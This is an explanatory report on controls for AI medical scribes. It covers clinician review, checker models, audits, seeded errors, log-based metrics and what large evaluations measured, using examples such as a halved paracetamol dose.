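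Source links also can't reveal an omission, because a missing sentence has no link to click. And if the transcript is wrong, a link to it makes the error look correct. In one of Zhou's examples, the speech software turned 4 mg of Rapamune, which transplant patients take to prevent rejection, into 4 mg of verapamil, a heart drug. A reviewer would need the recording to catch that error.

There is little evidence that source links change review. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed AI-drafted reports on 24 cases, with charts of the source data beside the text. They found that the charts helped them check section by section, but the reviews took as long as before because they still had to verify everything. Source links may therefore improve checking without saving time.

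Some tools highlight passages where the model was uncertain, to show the clinician where to look. *VERGE* found that the model's uncertainty tracked ambiguity in the source text and didn't point to any particular kind of error, so it was too imprecise for automatic correction but useful for choosing what to check next. This highlighting would do little in the paracetamol example, because the clinician's instruction was clear.

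Another version highlights every drug, dose and allergy, whatever the model's confidence, which would at least draw the GP's eye to the right line. Allergy and medication errors were the largest group that Fox and colleagues found, but they made up only 111 of 618 verified findings (18%). A GP who read only the highlighted text would miss most of the rest. GPs may also stop noticing colour that appears in the same places on every note, as they do with a standing disclaimer.

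Printing the clinician's spoken words beside each highlighted dose would combine the two and probably help most. The GP would then see both versions together without having to click.

### A second reader

The dictation study is the best historical evidence for having a second person check a note. Zhou's team found the errors by making its own transcript of each recording, replaying the audio at different speeds, and comparing every version of the note with that transcript. The team counted an error as clinically significant if it could plausibly change how someone interpreted the note and so affect the patient's care, including through billing or legal disputes.

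| Version | Errors per 100 words | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | 7.4 | 63.6% | 468 |
| After the transcriptionist | 0.4 | 14.7% | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 0.3 | 7.8% | 21 |

Reviews of AI scribes cite the overall fall in errors as evidence for human review, but most of that fall came before the doctor saw the note. Transcriptionists removed about nine in ten of the significant errors, and doctors then removed about half of the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair to the doctors, who saw only errors that a professional had already missed. But the transcriptionists also had the recording, no patients waiting, and no other work to do at the time.

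The study has no group of notes that doctors corrected alone, so it can't show what they would have caught without help. The researchers also probably undercounted the errors, because in a sample that two of them marked separately, each missed about a fifth of the errors the other found.

The result applies only partly to AI scribes, because a second reader also has to judge whether something the scribe left out belonged in the note, and may not have the training to do so. The comparison is close for the paracetamol, though. Someone listening to the recording would probably hear "two" and see that the note didn't reflect it, although the oxycodone instruction shows that this isn't certain. A second reader without the recording would almost certainly miss the error, because half the full dose of paracetamol is a reasonable prescription.

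Cost is the main obstacle. The dictations averaged under six minutes, but a GP who sees 25 patients for ten minutes each produces over four hours of audio a day. Some American clinics have nevertheless combined an ambient scribe with review by a human scribe. *For the record* cites one such scheme in which a standard measure of billable work rose by 12.1%, while after-hours documentation rose at first, then fell. Neither result shows whether the notes had fewer errors. It would be cheaper to send a second reader only the notes that start or change a high-risk drug, with the relevant minute of audio.

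### Software that compares draft with source

An automatic checker is usually a second language model that reads both the transcript and the draft. It suits the paracetamol case well because the draft contains the wrong dose and the transcript contains the right one. Fox and colleagues used AI models to find that error. They also cite a benchmark in which the best checker with access to the patient's record agreed with clinicians on 93.2% of statements in AI-written hospital summaries. In their companion paper, such checkers performed near chance on omissions.

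*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies that used language models as judges of medical AI. The judges' agreement with experts was often moderate to strong but varied a lot between tasks. Judges can favour longer or more fluent text, and may share the weaknesses of the models they assess. A checker built on the same model as the scribe might misread the paracetamol instruction in the same way, so a buyer should ask whether the two use different models.

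The number of flags clinicians see depends heavily on the checker's instructions. In the Fox audit, the checker upheld 9.3% of candidate errors in a sample of notes when given a strict instruction and 79.0% when given a lenient one. That is about one flag per note under the strict instruction and nine under the lenient one, counting some errors more than once. A GP is likely to notice a single flag but may miss a serious error, such as a halved dose, when it is listed among minor points about wording.

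A hospital can instead set the threshold from a target. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a checker that gives each sentence of a draft a score for how well the source supports it, and flags sentences below a threshold. To set the threshold, the hospital runs the checker on a batch of documents whose errors it already knows. The rule, slightly simplified, is:

(documents with a missed hallucination + 1) ÷ (documents tested + 1) ≤ target

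With 99 test documents and a target of 15%, the threshold has to leave no more than 14 documents with an unflagged hallucination. The result holds on average for similar documents. It isn't guaranteed for a particular note, or for a clinic whose consultations differ from the test batch.

A parallel procedure shows the clinician source sentences that seem important but are missing from the draft. At the 15% target, the checker flagged 8% to 24% of draft sentences and caught 83% to 95% of the hallucinations, as labelled by a stronger model. It also found around nine in ten omissions, far better than chance. To do this, it flagged under 30% of the source for rereading in short documents such as clinic conversations, but 62% to 66% for hospital stays. Running it cost about 3 cents for a clinic conversation and 87 cents for a long discharge summary.

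Bedi's team then had three clinicians, all co-authors, carry out 75 reviews, about half with flags on screen. The clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions without flags, while the clinicians and the software together covered 79.0% when flags were shown. A review took about 11 minutes either way.

The 79% includes every omission the software displayed, whether or not the clinician did anything about it. The share that clinicians marked themselves rose only to 60.3%, and that rise could be due to chance. Clinicians edited flagged sentences no more often than unflagged ones (51% against 58%). By an automated count, their editing reduced omissions equally with and without flags. Fewer than one flag in five pointed to a true omission, so ignoring many of them was reasonable.

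This is a small early study of one interface, but it raises a concern about entering a checker's own accuracy in the hazard log, because the checker may find a halved dose but the note improves only if the GP then changes it. Showing fewer flags would help, for instance only those for drugs, doses and allergies, as would holding the signature until the clinician has accepted or corrected each one.

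### Training and "Choose, Capture, Check"

Hospitals turn to training more readily than to any other control, but it has a mixed record against errors of attention. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a randomised trial in which mental health professionals trained to resist bias made fewer diagnostic errors in written cases, and another study in which similar training didn't help medical students. Trainee emergency doctors reported knowing more about bias after a course, but this doesn't show that they made fewer mistakes.

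Training specifically about AI doesn't seem to be enough. Smith and Judeh cite a 2026 randomised trial of diagnostic reasoning among physicians trained in AI literacy, and conclude that a model's mistakes can sway even doctors with this training. Because all the doctors in the trial were trained, it can't show how much the training helped.

Kuhn offers the most developed advice on what to teach. The method, called "Choose, Capture, Check", follows the order of a consultation:

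- **Choose.** Before the consultation, the clinician decides whether a scribe suits this patient and this visit. Kuhn advises more caution with interpreters, several relatives in the room, cognitive impairment, distress, unclear speech, noise, and visits that depend on physical examination or on reasoning nobody will say aloud.
- **Capture.** During the consultation, the clinician speaks findings and plans aloud, places the microphone well, says who is talking when that is unclear, and restates anything that changes, such as a corrected dose.
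- **Check.** Afterwards, the clinician looks for the errors scribes tend to make. Is the key information there, attributed to the right person, supported by the conversation, and in its final version?

Nobody has tested the method as a whole. Kuhn built it from a narrative review and clinical experience, and reports no trial. Its parts are sensible, and the first is the only control here that avoids a bad draft altogether. A rule against using the scribe with an interpreter would have prevented the errors that two scribes copied from interpreters' mistakes, at least in the form the scribes wrote them. But the clinician then has to type during the consultations that are already hardest, and patients who speak little English lose whatever benefit the scribe brings.

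The paracetamol error would have got past the method's first two steps, leaving only the final check to catch it. Kuhn lists medication reviews among the visits that suit a scribe, because the key information is likely to be spoken clearly. But the Fox audit found most errors in medication and allergies, and the clinician in this case stated the dose clearly and even called it the full dose. Hospitals that adopt the method should add a line telling clinicians to compare every dose.

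### When the supplier changes the model

A hospital approves one version of a scribe and then uses whatever the supplier releases next. Re-approval means testing the new version before clinicians rely on it, or at least very soon afterwards. The hospital can only do this if it knows there is a new version. Fox and colleagues couldn't get a version identifier from any of the three products they audited, so they could only record the dates of their notes.

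Smith and Judeh want hospitals to track changes to the tool's model, instructions, note templates and place in the workflow, since any of these can alter what it writes. They hold suppliers responsible for announcing changes. A workable test is to run each new version on a fixed set of recordings and compare its notes with the known correct ones.

A small test set can detect only frequent errors. If a new version makes no dose errors in 100 test notes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 error-free notes. A test set would quickly reveal a release that halves every two-tablet dose, but it wouldn't prevent the occasional error that the GP in the test case faces.

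Checking software also needs recalibrating, and Bedi's team advises doing this for each new summariser or setting in which its software is used. When the team later re-ran the software on the documents from the clinician study, the flags no longer matched those the clinicians had seen.

### A check before billing

Staff at American hospitals already review inpatient records before sending a claim to the insurer. Smith and Judeh propose using this review to catch problems that AI tools have caused in the record. By then the discharge summary, the coding and any AI prompts have all shaped the record, and the source material is usually still available.

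Their "prebill control plane" has five parts. Doctors lead governance and decide where AI may change clinical meaning. Reviewers can see the evidence behind each statement. Somebody tracks changes to the tools. Staff sample finished records and count unsupported statements and omissions. The hospital keeps the drafts, edits and approvals to reconstruct what happened. They suggest combining automated checks with expert review of risky cases, and don't expect staff to read every record.

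Nobody has tested this either. Smith and Judeh call it conceptual, and accept that it needs trained reviewers and may delay claims. If it works, they say, reviewers in a pilot should send more justified queries to doctors, and later corrections and refused claims should fall. If neither happens, they would put the effort elsewhere.

The check is of limited use to patients because it happens when the hospital prepares the bill. By then the patient has gone home and the GP may already have acted on the summary. Smith and Judeh prefer bedside checks when an error could affect immediate care. They also ask reviewers to concentrate on diagnoses and severity, which affect payment, so reviewers would probably miss a wrong paracetamol dose. The proposal makes more sense for catching a false diagnosis that would otherwise stay in the patient's record for years. It would be harder to copy in countries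 where no one compares the record with its sources before payment.

### What the time saving can pay for

Hospitals mostly buy scribes to save time, and most of these controls use up some of the time saved. In the largest comparison, scribes saved 16 minutes per eight hours of appointments, or 48 seconds a note for a clinician who sees 20 patients in that time. Kuhn lists smaller studies in the same range. Among 332 primary care doctors the saving was 57 seconds a note, and 45 doctors in eight outpatient disciplines saved a median of 34 seconds. Students in a simulation saved 16 seconds a visit. In a randomised trial of two products, only one reduced the time spent on notes, and the reduction was modest. Apart from the simulation, these are presumably savings after whatever checking the clinicians already did, so any new step would reduce them.

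By rough estimates with guessed timings, these checks could quickly use up the 16 minutes saved. Over 20 notes, a 30-second wait on each would take ten minutes, and ticking six boxes per note at two seconds each would take four. Typing the doses of eight new drugs at 15 seconds each would take two minutes. Reviewing a checker's flags at five seconds each would take less than two minutes with one flag per note, but 15 minutes with nine. Carefully comparing every draft with its source would take more than three and a half hours, at the 11 minutes per draft that Bedi's clinicians took.

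So the time a scribe saves isn't enough for thorough review, but a hospital can use it for a few steps aimed at the errors that matter most. Steps that do some of the work for the clinician are more useful per second than steps that only require a click. In this example, typing doses takes less time than ticking sections and is much more likely to catch the paracetamol error.

There are reasons to buy a scribe besides saving time. In one of the surveys Kuhn lists, burnout among 263 clinicians fell from 51.9% to 38.8% after 30 days of use, though the randomised trial found no clear improvement. A hospital whose doctors value being able to look at their patients again might reasonably accept a tool that saves no time once the checks are in place.

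## Measuring whether clinicians review the drafts

A hospital that uses its saved time for extra checks will want to know whether clinicians now catch more errors. The scribe and the record system already log much of what clinicians do with drafts, and a hospital can turn those logs into safety-behaviour metrics at little cost. But the logs record only clicks, keystrokes and times. Measuring the catch rate also requires someone to look for the errors that nobody noticed.

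### What the logs can show

| Metric | How to compute it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited share | Drafts signed without a change ÷ drafts signed | Whether those drafts needed a change |
| Text changed | Words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the signed note | Whether the changes corrected anything |
| Time to signature | Time of signing minus time the draft appeared | What the clinician was doing in between |
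| Time with the draft open | Minutes on screen, usually minus idle periods | Whether the clinician was reading |
| Transcript views | Drafts whose transcript the signer opened ÷ drafts signed | Checks from memory, and whether the signer compared anything |
| Corrections reported | Errors that clinicians flag ÷ drafts | Errors they fixed without reporting, and errors they missed |
| Incidents | Reported harm or near misses involving the tool | Harm that nobody noticed or traced to the note |

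Small differences in how studies time clinicians' work can greatly change the results. *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes* (Sanmark, 2026) analysed logs from 1,295 clinicians at Capio, a health company in Sweden. The median time between a clinician's first and last changes to a draft was 93 seconds. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) timed notes in 14 American emergency departments from the first keystroke or click until signature, leaving out pauses of more than a minute. The median for AI-assisted notes was 19.2 minutes. Emergency notes may well take longer to finish, but much of the twelvefold gap presumably comes from the definitions.

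Neither timing method measures reading very well. Under the Swedish definition, a GP who reads a draft for two minutes, corrects one dose and signs would register almost no editing time. Editing on a phone also took about twice as long as on a desktop computer, so a clinic that switched its staff to phones would appear to be reviewing more carefully.

Time to signature has one good use, which is to identify drafts signed too quickly to have been read properly. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, a small study of 248 presentations, estimates that reading its 44,589 words of drafts would take 3.1 hours, or about 240 words a minute. At that speed, its median draft of 168 words would take about 42 seconds to read, so a doctor who signs one five seconds after it appears can't have read it properly. A hospital could count these signatures, but a slow signature doesn't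 show that the doctor read the draft, since they may have been on the phone.

Transcript views may be a better sign that a clinician checked the draft than any of the timings, because clinicians have little other reason to open a transcript. No published evaluation seems to report transcript views.

### Why an edit rate misleads

The University of California, Davis, got its editing figures from its scribe's vendor, which used this formula, according to *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*:

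share of text retained = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced ÷ words in the final note)

Suppose a 200-word draft lists 80 units of insulin and the doctor corrects it to 8. That edit changes one word, or 0.5% of the draft. A colleague who rewrites 40 words of the same draft to suit personal taste changes 20% of it, but the insulin correction may have saved a life.

The share of drafts that clinicians sign unedited is just as ambiguous. For example, two hypothetical clinics each produce 1,000 drafts, and clinicians in both sign 70% of them unedited.

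| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with an error | 310 | 600 |
| Drafts signed unedited | 700 | 700 |
| Drafts edited, error corrected | 300 | 200 |
| Drafts edited, wording only | 0 | 100 |
| Errors signed into the record | 10 | 400 |
| Catch rate | 97% | 33% |

An edit log alone can't show whether clinicians review the drafts, because careful doctors with good software can make as few edits as doctors with poor software who barely read the drafts.

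Logs at Davis showed that physicians changed a median of 9% of the words in a draft and left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) untouched. These figures don't establish whether the physicians reviewed the drafts carefully. A Medical Economics commentary (2026) treats them as a sign of automation bias, but the same group of physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they rated. If two-thirds of drafts were sound, signing one in seven untouched looks cautious. However, the rated and logged drafts were different samples, and nobody checked whether the untouched drafts were the sound ones.

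Counting additions and deletions separately helps a little. In the small emergency study, clinicians added a median of 50 words to each draft and deleted a median of zero. The additions fit the finding that omissions are the most common error, although some were probably examination findings that nobody had said aloud. The median of zero deletions could mean that the scribe rarely invented anything, or that clinicians rarely noticed when it did.

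Edits do not always improve a note. *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation* (2026) searched drafts and signed notes for 251 terms that can stigmatise patients. About 21% of draft sections contained at least one, and the share was higher after clinicians had edited them. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025), physicians reviewed notes from an experimental diagnostic AI and from other clinicians, and saw a clinically significant reason to edit in 40% of cases. An independent panel then found no statistically significant improvement in the edited versions. The panel judged things like the diagnosis and treatment plan, so it might not have credited a corrected allergy.

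Some evaluations treat the signed note as the correct answer. Included Health, an American telehealth company, compared its scribe's drafts with the notes its clinicians submitted. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) justifies this on the grounds that clinicians must review every draft thoroughly. The drafts were 4% longer than the submitted notes and otherwise very similar. But if a draft halves a dose and the clinician misses it, the error appears in both texts and isn't counted, so poor review makes the scribe look more accurate.

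### What happens over months of use

The Swedish logs, which cover 18 months, are probably the best test so far of whether clinicians check drafts less as they get used to a tool, and they don't show a decline. Sanmark compared each clinician's first two months with the rest of the period. Median editing time was 84.0 seconds in the first two months and 84.5 seconds afterwards, and the share of notes with no recorded edits went from 42.4% to 41.2%.

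The flat line is mildly reassuring, but a hospital where clinicians reviewed drafts poorly from the first day would produce the same one. Users had about five hours of training before the logs began. The software also makes clinicians wait through a review period before they can transfer a draft to the record, which may have kept some of them from speeding up.

The biggest gap in the data is the 138,196 notes without edits. They make up 37% of the 376,596 notes, although the paper also gives a figure of about 42%. When the supplier followed up with users, it heard of at least three explanations. Some clinicians accepted the draft unchanged, others edited it later in the record system, and others discarded it and wrote their own. The researchers couldn't tell how common each was. The scribe does log which notes clinicians transfer, so a hospital that linked this log to the data on edits could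 at least exclude the discarded drafts. There may be many of these, since about a quarter of 17,780 recordings in the 14 American emergency departments never led to a signed AI note.

Sanmark's team left unedited notes out of its main analysis to avoid exaggerating the time saved. Kashiouris and colleagues excluded notes with zero or negative editing times as implausible data. Both decisions make sense in a study of efficiency, but researchers studying over-reliance would want to examine the drafts that were signed without edits.

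Clinicians also differ so much that comparing them with each other is risky. At Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed about 34% of a typical draft, and family doctors 8%. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* groups 207 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, into 175 moderate editors, 28 who rewrote heavily and four who made no changes on the study's measure. That measure counted everyday and clinical terms, so the four could still have corrected a number. Comparing clinicians with their own earlier pattern is probably more useful. If someone who usually changes 15% of the text drops to 1% without a change of software, a colleague should look at a few of their notes.

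### Estimating the catch rate by audit

A hospital that has kept a sample of recordings and drafts can check them against the signed notes as follows:

1. Software picks 100 signed notes at random, without telling the signers.
2. An auditor compares each draft with its recording and lists the errors that matter clinically.
3. The auditor checks whether each error is still in the signed note.

Suppose the signers corrected 12 errors and the auditors found 8 more that the signers missed. The catch rate is 12 ÷ (12 + 8), or 60%.

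That estimate is rough because it rests on only 20 errors. Its 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%, too wide to distinguish a mediocre safeguard from a fairly good one. Auditing 400 notes with the same error and catch rates would narrow it to about 49% to 70%. At 11 minutes a note, the time Bedi's clinicians took to review a draft, auditing 100 notes would take about 18 hours and 400 would take 73. The catch rate for serious errors is even less certain because they are rarer. If only four of the 20 errors were serious and the signers caught two, the interval would be 15% to 85%.

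The 60% is also too high if the auditors missed any uncorrected errors. Corrected errors are easy to find because software can highlight every difference between the draft and the signed note. Finding uncorrected ones takes careful listening, and even Zhou's researchers missed some in the dictated notes. If the auditors in this example found only half of the uncorrected errors, there were 16, and the catch rate was 12 ÷ 28, or 43%.

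Using two auditors who work separately gives a way to estimate what both missed:

uncorrected errors ≈ (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If A finds six errors, B finds six, and four are the same, they have found eight different errors, and the formula estimates that there are nine. The catch rate falls slightly, to 12 ÷ 21, or 57%. This assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. If the microphone never picked up a patient's quiet "no", both auditors will miss the error, and the estimated catch rate will be too high.

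Auditors also have to decide what counts as an error before they start. The audit by Fox and colleagues showed how much this definition can change the count. If every trivial omission counts as an error, even sensible doctors will have a very low catch rate. The hospital should then keep the definition fixed so that catch rates can be compared from year to year.

An audit like this is still much better than a guess. If a safety officer had entered 30% in the hazard log for lack of local data, and a second auditor found little that the first had missed, the officer could reasonably raise the figure to about 40%, the bottom of the interval.

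### Planting errors

Seeded errors are mistakes that the hospital puts into drafts to see whether clinicians correct them. Because the hospital knows how many it planted, it doesn't depend on auditors to find them. If clinicians correct 60 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the correction rate is about 50% to 69%. A random audit would need far more notes to reach the same precision. Airports test their security staff in a similar way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags.

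The simulations with planted omissions tested reviewers who had no patient in front of them. Planting errors in live care would measure what busy clinicians really do, but it would also put false information about real patients on a doctor's screen. The software could remove the error when the doctor signs, before anyone else reads the note, but that wouldn't protect a patient if the doctor prescribed from the draft first. The removal could also fail, and a hospital would find it very hard to explain to a family why it had altered a dose on purpose.

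Harmless errors, such as a wrong day for a follow-up call, would be safer to plant. But clinicians may rightly care less about those, so the results would be weak evidence of how carefully they check allergies. Staff could agree in advance to a programme that sometimes tests them without saying when, but patients haven't agreed to have their notes used this way, and an ethics committee would probably want them to be asked.

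A compromise between simulation and planting errors in live drafts would be to copy some of a doctor's own drafts at the end of a clinic, plant errors in the copies, and ask the doctor to review them in a system that can't write to the record. Unlike in most simulations, the doctor would remember the patients, and nobody could act on the false information. But the doctor would know it was a test, so the share of errors caught would probably be an upper limit on the share caught in everyday work. No hospital seems to have published results from this kind of test or from planting errors in live drafts.

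### What the large evaluations measured

The NHS's largest evaluation is Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is the source of the figure that appointments were 8.2% shorter. Clinicians at nine sites, including a GP practice, an emergency department and the London Ambulance Service, used a scribe made by Tortus in 17,452 consultations. At five sites, observers timed 104 clinicians before and after they got the tool. The median share of an appointment spent talking to, listening to or examining the patient rose from 70.0% to 86.5%. Clinicians also reported less mental strain, but they were volunteers and the surveys were unvalidated.

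The hospital had tried to measure note quality in earlier phases. With actors as patients, the share of notes that raters called good or very good rose from 43% to 100%. In real clinics there was no consistent improvement, which the hospital thought unsurprising because a clinician had checked every letter in both groups. The raters also agreed so poorly that the hospital dropped the scoring and relied on surveys and interviews in the main study. Dropping an unreliable score was reasonable, but the study then didn't measure how well clinician review worked, even though the hospital names that review as its protection against hallucinations and omissions.

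The governance work at each site focused on information governance and IT security and had to be finished before clinicians could start. The project also produced NHS T.E.S.T., a framework for choosing digital tools. One part covers seven areas of assurance, including cybersecurity, clinical safety and bias. The other scores benefits in 12 domains, from clinical effectiveness to environmental sustainability. A tool earns gold certification through strong evidence of impact, such as a randomised trial or a well-powered NHS pilot. It seems possible to supply that evidence without counting errors, as this evaluation did. Each site used one locked version of the software throughout, which was good for the study, but most hospitals won't use a scribe that way.

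The five-hospital American study that found 16 fewer minutes of documentation was published in JAMA. It followed more than 1,800 clinicians who adopted a scribe and 6,770 who didn't for over two years, according to Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*. The time saving looks solid, with a 95% interval of 13.7 to 18.3 minutes according to *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*. Adopters also saw about half an extra patient a week and brought in $167 more a month, but the time they spent in the record outside working hours didn't change significantly.

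Clinicians who used the scribe in more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time. They may have learned to use it well or had work that suited it, or they may have read their drafts less closely. Time savings alone can't distinguish these explanations, because they don't show whether clinicians spent less time typing or less time checking.

Hawaii Pacific Health, a medical group, asked its clinicians to audit their own notes. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* (Harvey, Morita and colleagues, 2026) reports ratings for 494 of more than 25,600 notes. Based on the counts for each rating, clinicians rated 85% of the 494 highly for accuracy and 81% for thoroughness, slightly below the percentages in the paper's text. They reported signing 21.1% without any edits. A self-audit is easy to run and finds the faults that clinicians notice, but a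 doctor who has forgotten a patient's allergy will rate a note that omits it as thorough.

The same study gives a reason to be wary of clinicians' reports about their own work. Before the pilot, 25 of 79 clinicians reported spending eight or more hours a week on records outside clinic time, and afterwards only six did. The record system's log, which covered the heavier users, showed a fall of 3.6 minutes a day, which could be due to chance. If clinicians can misjudge their time outside clinic by that much, their estimates of how carefully they read drafts are probably not much more accurate.

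### Is anyone counting the errors?

*The 10% nobody is counting*, published by the Australian medical news site The Medical Republic, reports on a panel in Birmingham about a 15-month British pilot in 55 practices. A speaker said the AI scribe got things wrong about one time in ten. According to the article, no public material from the pilot breaks those errors down by type, frequency or clinical risk, and when a doctor corrects a hallucinated dose, the correction is lost and nobody learns from it.

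The article isn't a reliable guide to the pilot. It relies on someone who was in the room, and its figures of 2.8 million minutes and 30,000 consultations imply an average consultation of an hour and a half. It also conflates the tool being wrong one time in ten with clinicians spotting nine in ten hallucinations, a rate nobody had measured. But its main complaint can be tested against the published evaluations.

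At the University of California, San Francisco, doctors could type comments about a note into the scribe's app. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) grouped 390 safety-related comments by topic. The largest group, 72 comments (18.5%), concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions, and 37 comments were about statements the scribe had attributed to the wrong person.

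Davis also asked physicians to rate each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if left uncorrected. The physicians found at least one error rated 4 or 5 in 19 of 356 drafts (5.3%). One draft told a patient to start aspirin for ankle pain, which wasn't the plan, and another wrongly recorded diabetes. If the 5.3% rate held for all 7,545 drafts in the pilot, about 400 contained a potentially serious error. The form took a median of 38 seconds to fill in, so a hospital can collect these ratings without much trouble, although most physicians rated fewer drafts than the 20 requested.

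| Evaluation | Scale | What it measured | Errors by type? | Errors that signers missed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great Ormond Street Hospital | 17,452 consultations with a scribe | Time, direct care, surveys, interviews | No | No |
| Mass General Brigham | About 8,600 clinicians | Time, visits, revenue | No | No |
| Sanmark | 236,153 edited notes | Editing time, surveys | No | No |
| Kashiouris and colleagues | 315,242 notes, 8.6% of them with AI | Editing time, speed of completion, surveys | No | No |
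| Harvey and colleagues | 494 rated notes | Time, burnout, self-audit | Only accuracy and thoroughness | No |
| *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* | 356 rated drafts | Error type and severity, text changed | Yes | No |
| Dai and colleagues | 467 comments from 50,123 consultations | What doctors complained about | Yes, by topic | No |

The complaint therefore applies to the largest evaluations but not to some smaller ones. The gap shown in the last column is more serious, because even the studies that sort errors by type include only the errors clinicians noticed.

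The Medical Republic suggests a one-tap button for reporting errors, but experience in San Francisco suggests it would help less than hoped. Doctors there commented on 467 of 50,123 consultations, or 0.9%. Of 470 physicians, 415 never commented, and one wrote 151 of the comments. At Davis, where the hospital asked physicians to look for faults, they found some in about a third of drafts. The scribes and hospitals differed, but most of the gap is probably because Davis asked. Dai and colleagues also note that doctors may correct an error without reporting it, so a lack of reports isn't evidence of safety.

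Software could instead compare every draft with its signed note and list the changes to drugs, doses, allergies and diagnoses. This would preserve corrections that are now lost, without extra work for the doctor, and a sudden rise in corrected doses would be a good early warning of a faulty release. The comparison would not find errors that doctors leave in.

### Targets and surveillance

Once a manager sets a target for one of these metrics, staff will find the easiest way to meet it. If no more than 20% of drafts may go through unedited, a GP can add a full stop to a draft that needs no changes. If every draft must stay open for a minute, the GP can answer an email in another window. A target for low incident numbers is the most dangerous, because staff can meet it most easily by not reporting incidents.

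The audited catch rate is harder to manipulate, because signers can raise it only by correcting more errors, and they don't know which notes the auditors will pick. Auditors can still raise it by being lenient, so if a hospital has a stake in publishing a good figure, somebody outside the department should do the audit.

Staff may also worry about who sees the logs. In the Swedish system, site managers can monitor how often clinicians edit and transfer drafts, to make sure that they use the tool properly. Doctors might reasonably fear that the same logs will be used against them in a disciplinary hearing or a negligence case. A patient's lawyer could, for example, cite a log showing that a doctor signed a note after four seconds. Doctors who feel watched may stop using the scribe, or leave drafts open on the screen so that they seem to have read them.

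Audits are also too small to judge individual doctors fairly. If the sample contains five errors from one doctor's drafts and the doctor caught two, the catch rate is 40%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 12% to 77%. It seems best to give managers the figures for a whole clinic and let each doctor see their own. Managers could reasonably see one doctor's figures if the pattern is extreme, such as hundreds of notes signed within seconds. Even then, a colleague should read some of the notes before anyone draws conclusions, because the doctor may be pasting drafts into the record system and editing them there.

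Measures of time carry a different risk, because they can reward hurried review. Some clinicians in the Great Ormond Street study feared that greater efficiency would lead managers to expect them to see more patients, and one said that "part of typing it up is processing the information". The economic model that accompanied the study estimates £658 million a year in extra capacity for England by assuming that emergency staff can spend 80% of the time saved on seeing more patients. If a board turns that assumption into a target, and clinicians meet it by reading their drafts faster, this would count as a success in a study that measured only time and patient numbers.
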